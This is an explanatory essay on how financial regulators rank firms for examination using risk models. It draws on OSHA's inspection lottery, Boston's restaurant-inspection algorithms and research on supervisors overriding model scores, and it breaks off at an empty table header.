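A hypothetical conduct regulator oversees 10,000 firms, of which 100 will seriously harm their customers in the next year. Its model flags 70 of those 100 firms (70% recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 firms. The model's precision is therefore 12.4%, since 70 of the 565 flagged firms are harmful. A random selection of 565 firms would include only about six harmful ones.

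Now suppose the regulator has enough examiners for only 200 visits, so the threshold alone no longer determines which firms get one. If staff pick 200 of the flagged firms at random, they will reach about 25 harmful firms. They should do better by starting with the highest scores, but recall and precision at a single threshold aren't enough to calculate how much better. They could reach anywhere from about 25 harmful firms, if the scores above the threshold carry no further information, to all 70 that the model flags, if it ranks them above every false alarm. The figure of 45 in the table is an assumption.

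| Firms visited (invented figures) | Visits | Harmful firms reached | Harmful firms missed | Needless visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged firms | 565 | 70 | 30 | 495 |
| The 200 highest scores | 200 | 45 | 55 | 155 |
| 200 flagged firms at random | 200 | 25 | 75 | 175 |
| 200 of all firms at random | 200 | 2 | 98 | 198 |

A team that can make 200 visits should therefore compare models by how many harmful firms each one ranks in its top 200 on past data. AUC is a poor guide because it also reflects how well a model orders firms ranked around 5,000th or 6,000th, which the team won't visit.

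Thresholds and ranked lists also work differently in a recession. More firms will score above a threshold of 0.25, and a team that has promised to examine every flagged firm will fall behind. A ranked list keeps the workload at 200 firms, but the firm in 200th place might have a 5% chance of causing harm in a good year and a 20% chance in a bad one. Managers who look only at the list may not notice that they are leaving out firms they would have examined a year earlier.

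Both methods treat small and large firms alike if they have the same score. Suppose a financial adviser has a 20% chance of causing £200,000 of harm, and an insurance broker has a 3% chance of causing £10 million. The adviser ranks higher by score, but the expected harm is £40,000 for the adviser and £300,000 for the broker. *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, makes a similar point about tax audits. If the US tax authority audits ten people with incomes above $10 million, nine audits may find nothing and the tenth may bring in $500,000. Auditors who want a high success rate will prefer poorer taxpayers whose errors are easy to prove, even though those audits recover little money.

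Ranking by expected harm lets large firms crowd out small ones. A small adviser's customers could lose their savings without the firm ever coming near the top of the list. One remedy is to rank firms within groups of similar businesses and give each group a share of the visits, although someone then has to decide the shares.

### When a visit is worth its cost

Ranking settles the order of visits, but managers also need to know how far down the list it is worth going. Let *p* be the probability that a firm will cause serious harm if nobody visits it, *a* the chance that a visit would avert the harm, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of the visit. On average the visit averts *p* × *a* × *H* of harm, so it is worth making when

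*paH* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*aH*)

Suppose a visit costs £20,000 and, if a firm would otherwise cause £2 million of harm, has a 25% chance of averting it. The visit is then worth its cost if the firm's probability of causing that harm is at least £20,000 / (0.25 × £2,000,000), or 4%. Among firms at exactly 4%, examiners would have to visit an average of 25 to reach one harmful firm and 100 to avert one case of harm. Those 100 visits would cost £2 million, the same as the harm averted. The rule only works with real probabilities, so analysts who trained their model on resampled data must correct its scores first.

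Supervisors can also use the rule to estimate the cost of having too few examiners. In the table, 25 of the 365 flagged firms that examiners do not visit are harmful, or 6.8%. Visiting all 365 would cost £7.3 million and avert £12.5 million of harm on average. Managers who work down the list until the budget runs out will never make this comparison, although it would be a good argument for a bigger budget.

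That argument holds only if the regulator has counted the right costs. The £20,000 covers only the regulator's own spending. If each firm also spends £30,000 of staff time answering examiners' questions, the threshold rises to 10%, and the extra 365 visits cost about £18 million, more than the harm they avert. If managers decide that a pound lost by a customer should count twice as much as a pound spent on supervision, the threshold falls from the original 4% to 2%. The chance that a visit works is usually the least certain number, and lowering it from 25% to 10% also raises the threshold from 4% to 10%.

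A better model would reduce both kinds of error, but managers would still have to decide how to trade one against the other. Lowering the threshold means examiners disturb more firms that have done nothing seriously wrong, but the extra visits might also save some customers from losing money. In the invented example, going from 200 visits to 565 reaches 25 more harmful firms and adds 340 needless visits. Leaving the threshold at 0.5, a common default for classifiers, is also a policy choice, and with these figures it would make sense only if a visit cost £250,000.

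In the FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026), its chair, Ashley Alder, argues that treating zero risk as the benchmark would in time reduce consumers' choice and access to products, and that the regulator "must be explicit about the trade-offs". One way to do that would be to publish the risk score above which it examines firms, along with how many risky firms that threshold would miss and how many needless visits it would cause. However, publishing the threshold might also help firms stay just below it.

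The same arithmetic shows why large firms get continuing attention whatever their scores. With £500 million at stake and the other figures unchanged, the threshold is 0.016%, and hardly any firm's risk is that low. For a firm that could do £100,000 of harm, the threshold is 80%, so a full visit is almost never worth its cost. Cheaper contact might still be worthwhile, since a £200 phone call with a 5% chance of averting the £100,000 loss has a threshold of only 4%.

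### Why the riskiest firm may be the wrong one to visit

In practice *a* varies between firms, although so far it has been the same for all of them. Suppose a lender has a 40% chance of causing serious harm because its owner means to cheat his customers and will hide the evidence. A routine visit has perhaps a 5% chance of stopping him. A second lender has only a 12% chance of causing harm, because its sales staff have misunderstood a rule, and a visit has a 50% chance of correcting this. With £2 million at stake in each case, the expected benefit of a visit is £40,000 at the first lender and £120,000 at the second.

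Examiners go to the first lender if the regulator ranks firms by predicted risk, and to the second if it ranks them by predicted benefit. Ranking by benefit does not settle whether the first lender needs a different response, such as an enforcement investigation.

The benefit of a visit is much harder to predict than a firm's risk. A risk model can be trained on what happened to past firms, but a benefit model has to estimate what would happen to the same firm with and without a visit, and only one of those ever occurs. Comparing visited firms with unvisited ones can mislead because supervisors tend to visit the firms that worry them most, and those firms may do worse than the rest even if every visit helped. Choosing firms to visit by lottery solves this problem because the two groups are then alike on average. A US safety inspectorate has done this for years, mainly because it was short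 of staff.

### A lottery among dangerous workplaces

The evidence comes from outside finance. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studies inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee.

Each year OSHA collected injury figures from at least 60,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary one. The 2008 primary list included workplaces that in 2006 had at least 11 injuries per 100 full-time workers that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer, or at least 9 that led to time off. Each local office then entered the number of inspections it expected to manage, and software drew that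 many workplaces at random from its primary list. Offices that finished their primary list did the same with the secondary one.

OSHA thus used a threshold to make the list and a lottery to cut it to the number of workplaces it could inspect. The lottery created a large experiment, and for the lists from 2001 to 2010, Johnson and colleagues compared 6,977 cases in which the software picked a workplace and 9,164 in which it did not. They counted the serious injuries, meaning those that kept someone off work, that occurred in the following five years.

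Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries on average, a reduction of 9%. The researchers valued an inspection at roughly $125,000, or about 35 times what it cost OSHA, using an estimate of about $53,500 for the social cost of a serious injury. That ratio excludes whatever employers spent to make their workplaces safer.

The 9% figure is adjusted because the draw did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. Within about four years, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces that the software drew and 28% of those that it did not. Without the adjustment, the drawn group had about 3.8% fewer serious injuries. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reviewed an earlier version cautiously in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The analysis that the researchers had specified in advance found a reduction of 3%, just short of statistical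 significance (p = 0.07), or about 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. That estimate is probably too low, because it covered four years and did not correct for late visits to the comparison group. Even so, preventing 0.8 injuries would be worth about $43,000, while an inspection costs $3,400, so inspecting these workplaces would be justified even at the lower estimate.

The researchers then estimated what would have happened if OSHA had made the same number of inspections but chosen the workplaces differently. They trained one set of models to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection. They also used a causal forest, an adaptation of the random forest, to look for the types of workplace where inspections made the most difference. The inputs included past injuries, industry, size and earlier inspections. The researchers trained the models on a random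 half of the lottery cases, tested them on the other half and repeated this 250 times.

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest past injuries | 1.9 times as many |
| Highest predicted injuries | 2.1 times as many |
| Highest estimated benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

The better choices could have been worth up to $850 million over the decade. The 1.9 in the table is the most striking result because that method needs no machine learning. Conversable Economist explains that it averages injuries over four years, so a workplace that had one terrible year and then fixed the problem no longer goes to the top of the list. This change alone produced about three-quarters of the possible gain. The blog suggests using machine learning to find out how much better an agency could do, then looking for a simple rule that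 officials can explain and that achieves most of the improvement.

Some of the gain may also come from workplace size. OSHA's lists ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, while the models predicted the number of injuries, which tends to favour large sites. The equivalent change for a financial supervisor would be to rank firms by expected harm instead of probability, which would not require a new model either.

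Selecting workplaces by predicted benefit did barely better than selecting them by predicted risk. In a further test on the lists from 2007 to 2010, it did slightly worse. The workplaces with the highest predicted injuries had about 0.8 to 1.0 fewer injuries a year if the lottery selected them, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for those with the highest estimated benefit. The margins of error overlap, so neither method was clearly better. A workplace with many injuries has many to prevent, which may explain why risk was a good guide to benefit. The connection could easily be weaker in finance, as it was for the two invented lenders.

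All these gains are estimates from past data, and OSHA did not try out the new rules. Firms might change their behaviour if they knew that the inspectorate had changed its targets, so Johnson and colleagues looked for such an effect near the lists' cut-offs. Workplaces just above the cut-off for the primary list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years than those just below it. Yet among workplaces that inspectors did not visit, injuries were much the same above and below the cut-off. This is reassuring, but OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cut-offs usually changed from year to year. Banks and brokers that knew their supervisor's threshold might well react more strongly.

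Workplace injuries are also much easier to study than financial misconduct. The workplaces in the comparison group averaged 4.6 serious injuries a year, so a 9% change was detectable. In the invented example, only 12.4% of the flagged firms will cause serious harm. If visits prevented a quarter of those cases, a trial would need about 1,600 visited firms and 1,600 unvisited ones to have the customary 80% chance of detecting the effect. At 200 visits a year, the trial would take eight years and would estimate only the average effect across all flagged firms. Estimating which types of firm benefit most would take longer. A financial supervisor may therefore have to start with predicted risk and rely on examiners' judgement about which firms are likely to respond.

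*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024), an article for a general audience, argues that other agencies could make similar gains, but acknowledges concerns about the transparency and fairness of "black box" models. OSHA's programme still uses simple rules. According to Claims Journal (2025), inspectors may now select a workplace for a high injury rate in 2023, or for a rate that has been rising and is at least twice the private-sector average. They may also select one whose rate is suspiciously far below its industry's average, or one that submitted no figures. Financial supervisors could borrow these last two rules, because a model that relies on regulatory returns will tend to give a low risk score to a firm that falsifies them and may give no score to a firm that files nothing.

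### How the FCA sets priorities

In a consultation on its mission, the FCA wrote that it neither had nor aimed to have the resources to monitor every firm individually, as Reichman reported in *FCA admits lack of resources to monitor small firms*. It added that data science was helping it pick out individual firms for attention, using complaints and the returns that firms such as financial advisers file. Nikhil Rathi has since cited predictive analytics of complaints as one way the FCA finds the firms that pose the biggest risks, according to *Look at all these interventions*, by the law firm Linklaters.

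The FCA's recent plans cover cases as well as firms. In its *Annual work programme 2025/26* (2025), the FCA promised to simplify triage, the sorting of incoming reports and intelligence, and to put more effort into higher-risk cases and less into lower-risk ones, partly through automation. It also promised to make wider use of data to find the riskiest firms and individuals, and to use network analytics to find groups of connected firms that cause harm. Its *Annual work programme 2026/27* (2026) continues these plans, with analytics to identify the greatest harms faster and supervision that varies with risk.

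Triage and forecasting use similar tools but select from different groups. In triage, staff rank matters that customers or employees have already brought to the regulator. A forecast ranks all firms, including those nobody has reported. The difference matters most for small firms. A lender with 200 customers may receive two complaints one year and four the next, which are too few for any model to distinguish worsening conduct from chance without other data. If none of the lender's customers complains, better triage will do little for them.

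Linklaters expected the FCA's models to reveal more problems at smaller firms. It also expected faster and more volatile interventions, with a risk that the regulator would act on too little information. The FCA's published plans describe what the analytics are for but give no threshold or error rate that an outsider could use to judge that risk.

The 2025/26 programme offers less intensive supervision to firms that are "demonstrably seeking to do the right thing". This can conflict with choosing firms by predicted benefit, because a willing firm that has a problem is likely to fix it once an examiner points it out. If two firms are equally risky, a regulator that wants to prevent the most harm should often visit the more cooperative one. The offer still seems fair, and it saves visits if such firms are less likely to cause harm.

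Contact that takes less staff time than a visit may ease the conflict, because a willing firm might only need to be told about its risks. In *Modernising our supervisory model* (2025), a letter to chief executives, the FCA takes this approach with firms that have dedicated supervisory teams. It will tell them more about the risks it sees in their businesses so that they can deal with them, and will "dial up (or down)" its own work as those risks change. The FCA also plans to give more firms a named contact, and to use time saved on routine casework to deal with the most harmful cases sooner. In the invented example, the time saved would allow more than 200 visits, and the next firms on the list would be worth visiting.

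## How supervisors follow or override the forecast

The supervisor of car lenders nearly dismissed the flag for Marlow Street Finance because of the loans the firm had bought in February, but the complaints changed his mind. A colleague who distrusts models might have ignored the score. Another might have ordered the examination simply because 0.31 is above 0.25, an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Someone who had suspected the firm for years might have welcomed the score as confirmation, but would have dismissed a low one.

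All but one of these people send examiners to the firm, so the authority can't use its record of visits to tell them apart. A high rate of agreement with the model is also weak evidence that supervisors follow it, because they might have visited the flagged firms anyway. This may often be true of failing banks, since closures are "almost never a surprise to supervisors", according to *Supervising Failing banks* (2026), a set of slides on American bank failures.

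An override is a supervisor's decision to depart from the model's score or ranking. It should help when the supervisor has relevant information that the model lacks. How often that happens depends partly on how well supervisors judge firms without a model.

### How much a rating depends on the examiner

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that different examiners gave the same American banks. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Both use the CAMELS scale. A bank's health should not depend on whose turn it is, so a persistent gap between federal and state ratings suggests a difference between the examiners.

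Researchers found that federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades in data from 1996 to 2010, and state examiners made 38%. The federal share was 69% for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, which signal real concern. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal examiners' downgrades.

Most examinations left the rating unchanged, so the average effect was small. At the first federal examination, about 7 more banks in 100 were downgraded than upgraded, and at the next state examination, about 5 more in 100 were upgraded than downgraded. Still, a switch from state to federal examiners changed a bank's rating by about a third of the rating's standard deviation over time. The gap between state and federal ratings was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

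A tougher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. But states with more lenient regulators had higher bank-failure rates, and a bank was more likely to fail later if its state examiners had been especially lenient compared with its federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that leniency probably delayed corrective action. State regulators were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where they lacked money and staff. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation.

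American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported that state regulators disputed some of the data and complained that two of the four authors worked in the Federal Reserve System. The 2013 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* said that inconsistency "adversely impacts" the effectiveness of regulation, but the published abstract says only that it "may" do so. Later researchers still rely on the gap. *Supervising Failing banks*, for example, uses the rotation to estimate the effects of stricter supervision during the 2008 crisis.

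A model trained on these ratings would learn a mixture of tough and lenient judgements. Its inputs could also shift, because banks reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners. A model gives identical returns the same score, whereas two supervisors may override that score in opposite directions. But the model can also make the same mistake about every similar firm.

Euro-area supervisors also use judgement when they combine a bank's component scores into an overall score. Oprica and Bobeică (2026), in a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, found that supervisors adjust the weights of the components to reflect qualitative information, which smooths fluctuations in the final assessment. Smoothing helps if a bad quarter is noise, but if it is the start of a decline, supervisors lose the time that an early warning could have given them. A policy brief based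 on the paper, *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, notes that few studies have measured how much judgement affects the results of supervision.

### Restaurant inspectors and two algorithms

The best experimental evidence on overrides comes from restaurant hygiene, not finance. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) studied a pilot in February and March 2016 in a large American city. An earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), names the city as Boston. The city's inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but had time to reach only about 40% of them.

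Before each of four two-week periods, inspectors ranked the restaurants in their area in the order they planned to visit them. The city then added restaurants from two other rankings. One used only the average number of past violations at each restaurant. The other came from a random forest trained on past violations and data from the review site Yelp, including ratings, prices and opening hours. The city shuffled the restaurants from all three rankings into a single list for each inspector and asked the inspectors to visit them in that order. The inspectors knew that the city's data team had added some restaurants, but nobody told them explicitly that algorithms had chosen those restaurants.

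Inspectors scored each violation from 1 point for a minor defect, such as standing water, to 5 for something likely to make diners ill, such as poor refrigeration.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Random forest alone | 108 | 27% | About 12 |
| Average of past violations alone | 97 | 29% | About 12 |

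Inspectors found about 5 more points per visit, equivalent to one more serious violation, at restaurants that only an algorithm had chosen. The random forest did no better than the simple average, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference of about 4 points either way. Yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the overrides reduced the gain from the lists. Inspectors visited about 227 of the 498 restaurants in the table, or 46%. If they had followed the shuffled lists, they would have visited about 46% of each group, including 93 of the 205 restaurants that only an algorithm had chosen. They visited about 57. If they had made the other 36 visits instead of visiting restaurants they chose themselves, they would have found about 180 more points. By this estimate, overrides lost almost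 40% of the gain the lists offered. The calculation assumes that the unvisited restaurants were as dirty as the visited ones, which nobody checked.

Inspectors most often explained their choices by distance, but a restaurant that an algorithm had selected was often closer than the one they visited next. Nor did they clearly favor restaurants that were more overdue for inspection. The restaurants they chose had gone an average of 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 and 153 days for those the two algorithms selected, a difference that could be due to chance. Inspectors also did not give noticeably more weight to serious violations or popular restaurants. Glaeser and colleagues suspect that they relied on rules of thumb, such as going to older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants, but the evidence for this is weak.

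The inspectors may have had a better reason that the data could not capture. The algorithms chose more restaurants serving ethnic cuisine than the inspectors did, and some inspection departments worry about whether such targeting is fair. In the 2019 draft, Glaeser and colleagues say that their results do not imply that inspectors decided poorly. In the published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), they conclude that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to consider other objectives, but that these overrides did not improve outcomes. Past violations are also an imperfect guide, since a restaurant may have a long record because its previous inspector was strict.

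The 40% loss may not carry over to finance. A restaurant inspector finds out within hours whether a kitchen is dirty, while a bank supervisor may wait years to learn whether a worry was justified. The Boston inspectors also changed areas every two years, so they had limited time to get to know each restaurant. A supervisor who has followed one large bank for a decade has far more private knowledge, but fewer chances to learn whether that knowledge improves her decisions.

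### What supervisors know that the model lacks

The researchers also interviewed managers at 29 other American inspection departments. One argued that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more visits as the season approaches, because busy kitchens fall behind on hygiene, and that software might miss this. This is a good reason for an override, but the department could also add the distance to the stadium and the date of the first game as inputs. Similarly, if many car lenders buy loans from one another, the authority could ask about purchases like Marlow Street's on the quarterly return.

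Overrides of this kind may be common in banks' own credit decisions, which resemble supervision in some ways. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, studied 37,449 ratings that a large US bank gave its business borrowers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard rated each borrower from 1 (low risk) to 15 (high risk), and managers could change the rating. They often did, mostly towards higher risk, and some changes were large, such as from 7 to 13. The adjustments depended partly on the individual manager.

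Machine-learning models could reproduce the managers' ratings with more than 95% accuracy, mainly from financial data. Many of the overrides therefore seem to have followed patterns that the bank could have built into its scorecard. However, some borrowers appear more than 50 times in the data, which may have made their ratings easier to predict. Harding and Vasconcelos did not test whether the managers were right. Defaults would have been a poor test because fewer than 1% of the loans defaulted and the bank often renegotiated loans. They cite a study by Carter and Hersh (2020) in which most managers at another large bank kept their beliefs about loans after seeing an algorithm's results.

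*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment at a large European savings bank. The experiment compared investment advice produced by AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow it, especially for riskier investments. But the bankers were advising customers and did not have to ration visits among thousands of firms, so the experiment does not show that supervisors could have the final say without making a model's advice less useful.

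### Accepting a score without checking it

Automation bias is most dangerous when a score is too low. Suppose Marlow Street's return had shown arrears of 1.1% because someone misplaced the decimal point. The model might have given the firm a score of 0.05, and a supervisor who trusted it would have moved on to another lender. When a score is too high, supervisors examine the firm and may find the mistake. Nobody examines a firm because its score is low, so an error that lowers the score can last for years.

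Explanations are a natural remedy, because a supervisor who sees that the score depends on arrears of 1.1% might notice that the figure looks odd. *Credit where credit is due*, a 2025 FCA research note, describes a similar test with consumers. In an online experiment, the FCA showed participants different kinds of explanation for algorithm-assisted credit decisions and tested whether they could spot errors caused by wrong data or by flaws in the algorithm's logic.

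Participants liked learning about the algorithm's inner workings and felt more confident about challenging its decisions, but this information had inconsistent effects on their ability to find errors. The researchers suggest that more information gives people more to check. They also suggest that explaining the algorithm's logic may lead people to ask whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the logic was sound. A supervisor could make the same mistake with Shapley values by confirming that arrears raised the score without asking whether the arrears came with the purchased loans.

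Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas led an experiment with a similar result, ScienceBlog reports. An AI system predicted from people's online biographies whether they were teachers or professors, and participants could override its predictions. Explanations of the predictions did not lead participants to make better or fairer decisions.

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published one, tested how financial supervisors judge firm-risk scores, so the size of the problem in supervision is unknown. Supervisors do worry about it. Pedro Machado of the ECB listed the loss of staff skills and the lack of explainability among five risks of using AI in supervision, according to the consultancy iason (2025). These two risks could reinforce each other, because someone who has rarely assessed a lender unaided will find it harder to tell when a score is wrong.

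Requiring a person to approve every decision does not solve the problem if that person approves everything. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, think keeping overall accountability may matter more than having a person approve each decision.

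### Why pilots do or don't enter daily work

When one of the American inspection departments surveyed its 36 inspectors, 39% said they had never used its algorithm's recommendations, and so had neither followed nor overridden them. Only four used them every week, though nearly half of the inspectors described the tool as useful or extremely useful. Most users looked at the recommendations monthly, quarterly or when they moved to a new district, so they may have treated the rankings as background reading rather than as a weekly plan.

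Seven of the 29 departments used some data to guide inspections, and those that had tried sophisticated methods had gone back to simpler ones. Most of the others thought they had too little data or technical skill to start, although every department already had its past inspection results. In Boston, averaging past results had worked about as well as the random forest. Three-quarters of the departments were behind on their inspections, so calculating these averages in a spreadsheet might have been worth trying.

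Inspectors and analysts at the Banco de España help design its AI tools so that the tools fit their working routines, according to the bank's *Supervision Report 2025*. Staff across the bank proposed more than 140 uses for AI. A committee that included members of the bank's governing bodies and outside experts heard the case for 15 of them, and the bank chose two strategic projects for banking supervision. Both are meant to reduce manual work and give supervisors a fuller view of each institution.

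Other ideas are still at an early stage. More than 40 experts from the Banco de España and other authorities took a four-week course on generative AI, which led to a prototype for analysing audit reports. The bank does not publish how often its 565 supervisory staff use its tools or depart from their output. Its approach is sensible, but outsiders can't yet tell whether it works better than giving supervisors finished tools.

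Elsewhere, supervisors have adopted AI faster for paperwork, such as summarising documents, than for analysis. Only 45.7% of respondents to Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* use it for data analysis. This may be partly because a supervisor can check a summary against the document in a few minutes, while checking a forecast takes a year or more and acting on one may mean an awkward meeting with a bank.

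The organisation around the model matters too. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) lists data governance, staff and IT infrastructure among the challenges that central banks face with generative AI. Central Banking's *AI 'toys' must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (November 2026) described the difficulty of combining agility with strong data and governance structures. A small team can build a forecasting model quickly from a copy of last year's returns. Using it every quarter requires people to correct late returns, answer supervisors' questions and decide who must respond to a flag. This work may help explain the gap in Prenio's survey between tools that authorities considered successful and tools that staff depended on.

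### Recording judgements and reasons

If a supervisor sees the score first, she can go straight to the flagged firms, which saves time. But the score may influence how she reads the rest of the file, and the authority won't know what she would have decided without it. If she records her own view first, the authority can compare it with the score. It could then show her the score and ask for a final view. The change between her first and final views would directly measure the forecast's influence.

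At five minutes per firm, recording a view on 10,000 firms would take more than 800 hours, and nobody follows most small firms closely enough to have a view. An authority could limit the exercise to firms with an assigned supervisor, plus a random sample of the rest. People may also defend a judgement once they have written it down. The Boston inspectors ranked restaurants before they saw the algorithms' choices, and then mostly followed their own rankings. The pilot had no group that saw the algorithms' choices first, so it is unclear whether ranking first made a difference. A financial authority could test this by randomly selecting cases in which supervisors see the score before recording a view.

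When supervisors give written reasons for overrides, an analyst can later check a specific claim such as "Arrears came with loans bought in February", but not "I know this firm". If several supervisors give the same reason, the model probably lacks an input. But if only overrides require an explanation, a busy supervisor can avoid writing one by accepting the score. To prevent this, the authority could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where supervisors agreed with the model, including some with low scores.

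Examiners have to visit some unflagged firms to find harmful ones that both the model and the supervisor missed, because the reasons given for overrides don't cover those firms. In the earlier example of 10,000 firms, 30 of the 9,435 unflagged firms were harmful. A random sample of 50 unflagged firms would have only about a 15% chance of including any of them, and examiners would need about 315 visits on average to find one.

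Authorities can improve those odds by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. If 10 of the 30 were among the 500 highest-scoring unflagged firms, 50 visits to that group would find one of them on average. Some visits should still go to firms with very low scores, because a false return is most likely to escape notice there. Cheaper checks, such as calling a few customers, would allow a larger sample.

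### Testing whether overrides help

The share of overrides that are correct is as misleading as a model's accuracy, because most flagged firms are harmless. In the same example, a supervisor who dismissed every flag would be right 88% of the time but would miss all 70 harmful firms the model found.

A better test compares the firms that supervisors remove from the model's list with those they put in their place. Suppose the model ranks 200 firms for examination, and supervisors replace 40 of them with 40 of their own choice. Normally examiners would visit only the replacements, and the authority would learn nothing about the firms that supervisors had removed. For the test, examiners visit both groups without knowing which firms belong to which. The net effect of the overrides is

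problems found at added firms − problems found at removed firms

Overrides improve the list when examiners find serious problems at more of the added firms than the removed ones. If they find such problems at 10 added firms and 6 removed ones, the list has a net gain of 4 firms with serious problems, whereas counts of 5 and 12 would mean a net loss of 7.

One year's result would not be enough to show whether overrides make a difference. If they made none, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 10 against 6 about one time in four. If the same rates continued for four years, the totals would be 40 against 24, a gap that chance alone would produce only about one time in forty. At £20,000 per visit, examining the 40 removed firms would cost £800,000 a year. Visiting a random half of them and doubling the count would halve the cost but give a less precise result.

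Judging overrides by the number of problems found can also be unfair to supervisors who are trying to prevent the most harm. Suppose examiners find 6 problems at the removed firms, each costing customers £1 million, and only 4 at the added firms, each costing £3 million. The overrides reduced the number of problems found by 2 but raised the harm uncovered from £6 million to £12 million. Managers should decide which measure to use before they see the results.

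The test would be more useful if supervisors recorded why they overrode the forecast. It might show that overrides based on a fact missing from the firm's regulatory return improve the list, while those based on a general suspicion of one type of firm make it worse. The authority could then let supervisors act on missing facts without further approval, and ask for a second opinion when they have only a suspicion.

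## Acting on a forecast before harm occurs

Marlow Street Finance agreed to stop lending after two examiners found nineteen loan files without an affordability check. If its supervisor had stopped it in April, when his only evidence was a score of 0.31, some borrowers would have avoided loans they could not repay. But if the score was an accurate probability, about seven in ten lenders like Marlow Street would have survived the year. The supervisor also could not have told the firm what it had done wrong or how to fix it.

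### From closer monitoring to loss of authorisation

A supervisor who is worried about a firm can start by monitoring it more closely, such as by asking for monthly figures instead of quarterly ones. The supervisor can also visit the firm or request specific information, such as a sample of complaints. If that isn't enough, the supervisor can order an independent review, which the FCA calls a Skilled Person Review. An outside specialist inspects the firm, usually at the firm's expense, and reports to the regulator. Restrictions, such as a ban on taking new customers, cost the firm more. The firm can accept them voluntarily, or the regulator can impose them. In the worst cases, the regulator withdraws the firm's authorisation, which ends its regulated business.

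A score alone can justify the cheaper responses because a mistake does little damage. In the earlier invented example, a model flagged 70 harmful firms and 495 harmless ones. If answering a supervisor's questions takes £1,000 of each firm's time, the harmless firms lose £495,000 in total. If the supervisor instead stopped them from taking new business for four months, at a cost of £200,000 each, they would lose £99 million. Even if the halt had a 50% chance of averting £2 million of harm at each harmful firm, it would save customers only £70 million on average.

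Further evidence changes the balance. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a finding = odds before × (share of harmful firms with the finding / share of harmless firms with it)

Suppose missing affordability checks are ten times as common at harmful firms as at harmless ones. The odds that a flagged firm is harmful start at 70 to 495, a probability of 12%. If examiners find that checks are missing, the odds rise to 700 to 495, or 59%. Halting 100 flagged firms with missing checks would avert about £59 million of harm and cost the harmless ones about £8 million. If examiners only confirm the arrears that produced the score, the odds don't change, because the score already reflects those arrears.

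British firms agree to most of the restrictions they face. In the year to March 2026, the FCA recorded 369 voluntary outcomes, 321 of them voluntary requirements, and took action on its own initiative in only 13 cases. But Priya Giuliani, a consultant writing for the trade body UK Finance, says these agreements can feel more like a "voluntary headlock". A firm that signs has no imposed decision to appeal, so if the supervisor's case rests mainly on a forecast, nobody outside the regulator may ever test it.

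The FCA cancelled the authorisation of 1,264 firms in the same year. Most of the grounds it lists for cancellation are facts it can establish without a forecast, such as an unpaid fee, a missing return or an unused permission.

### What the law requires

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can impose a requirement on a firm that is failing, or is likely to fail, to meet the conditions for authorisation. It can also do so to advance one of its objectives, such as protecting consumers. This wording allows the FCA to act on forecasts. But the FCA must give its reasons in writing, and a firm would struggle to respond if the only reason given were a model's score.

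The FCA recently stopped BeAccount, an electronic money firm, from providing payment services and told it to return customers' funds. It acted partly on a forecast, because it considered that the firm no longer met, or was unlikely to meet, the conditions for authorisation. As evidence, it cited specific failings, including the firm's inability to show that it was following the rules on risk assessment and customer checks.

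The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) relies more openly on judgement. Its Proactive Intervention Framework places each firm in one of five stages, based on how close supervisors think it is to failure. The risk to the firm's viability is low at stage 1 and moderate at stage 2. At stage 3 the firm is at risk unless it acts, and at stage 4 the danger is imminent. By stage 5 the firm is being wound up or the authorities are managing its failure. Supervisors ask for more at each stage, and at stage 3 they may tell a firm to carry out its recovery plan or stop paying dividends. A forecast can inform the choice of stage, but the PRA must use its powers under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to compel a firm to act.

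A 1991 law gave American bank regulators a more mechanical system, called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital ratios. A bank whose total capital is below 8% of its risk-weighted assets is undercapitalised. It must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets, regulators must generally put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days.

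| Power | Evidence | Notice | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
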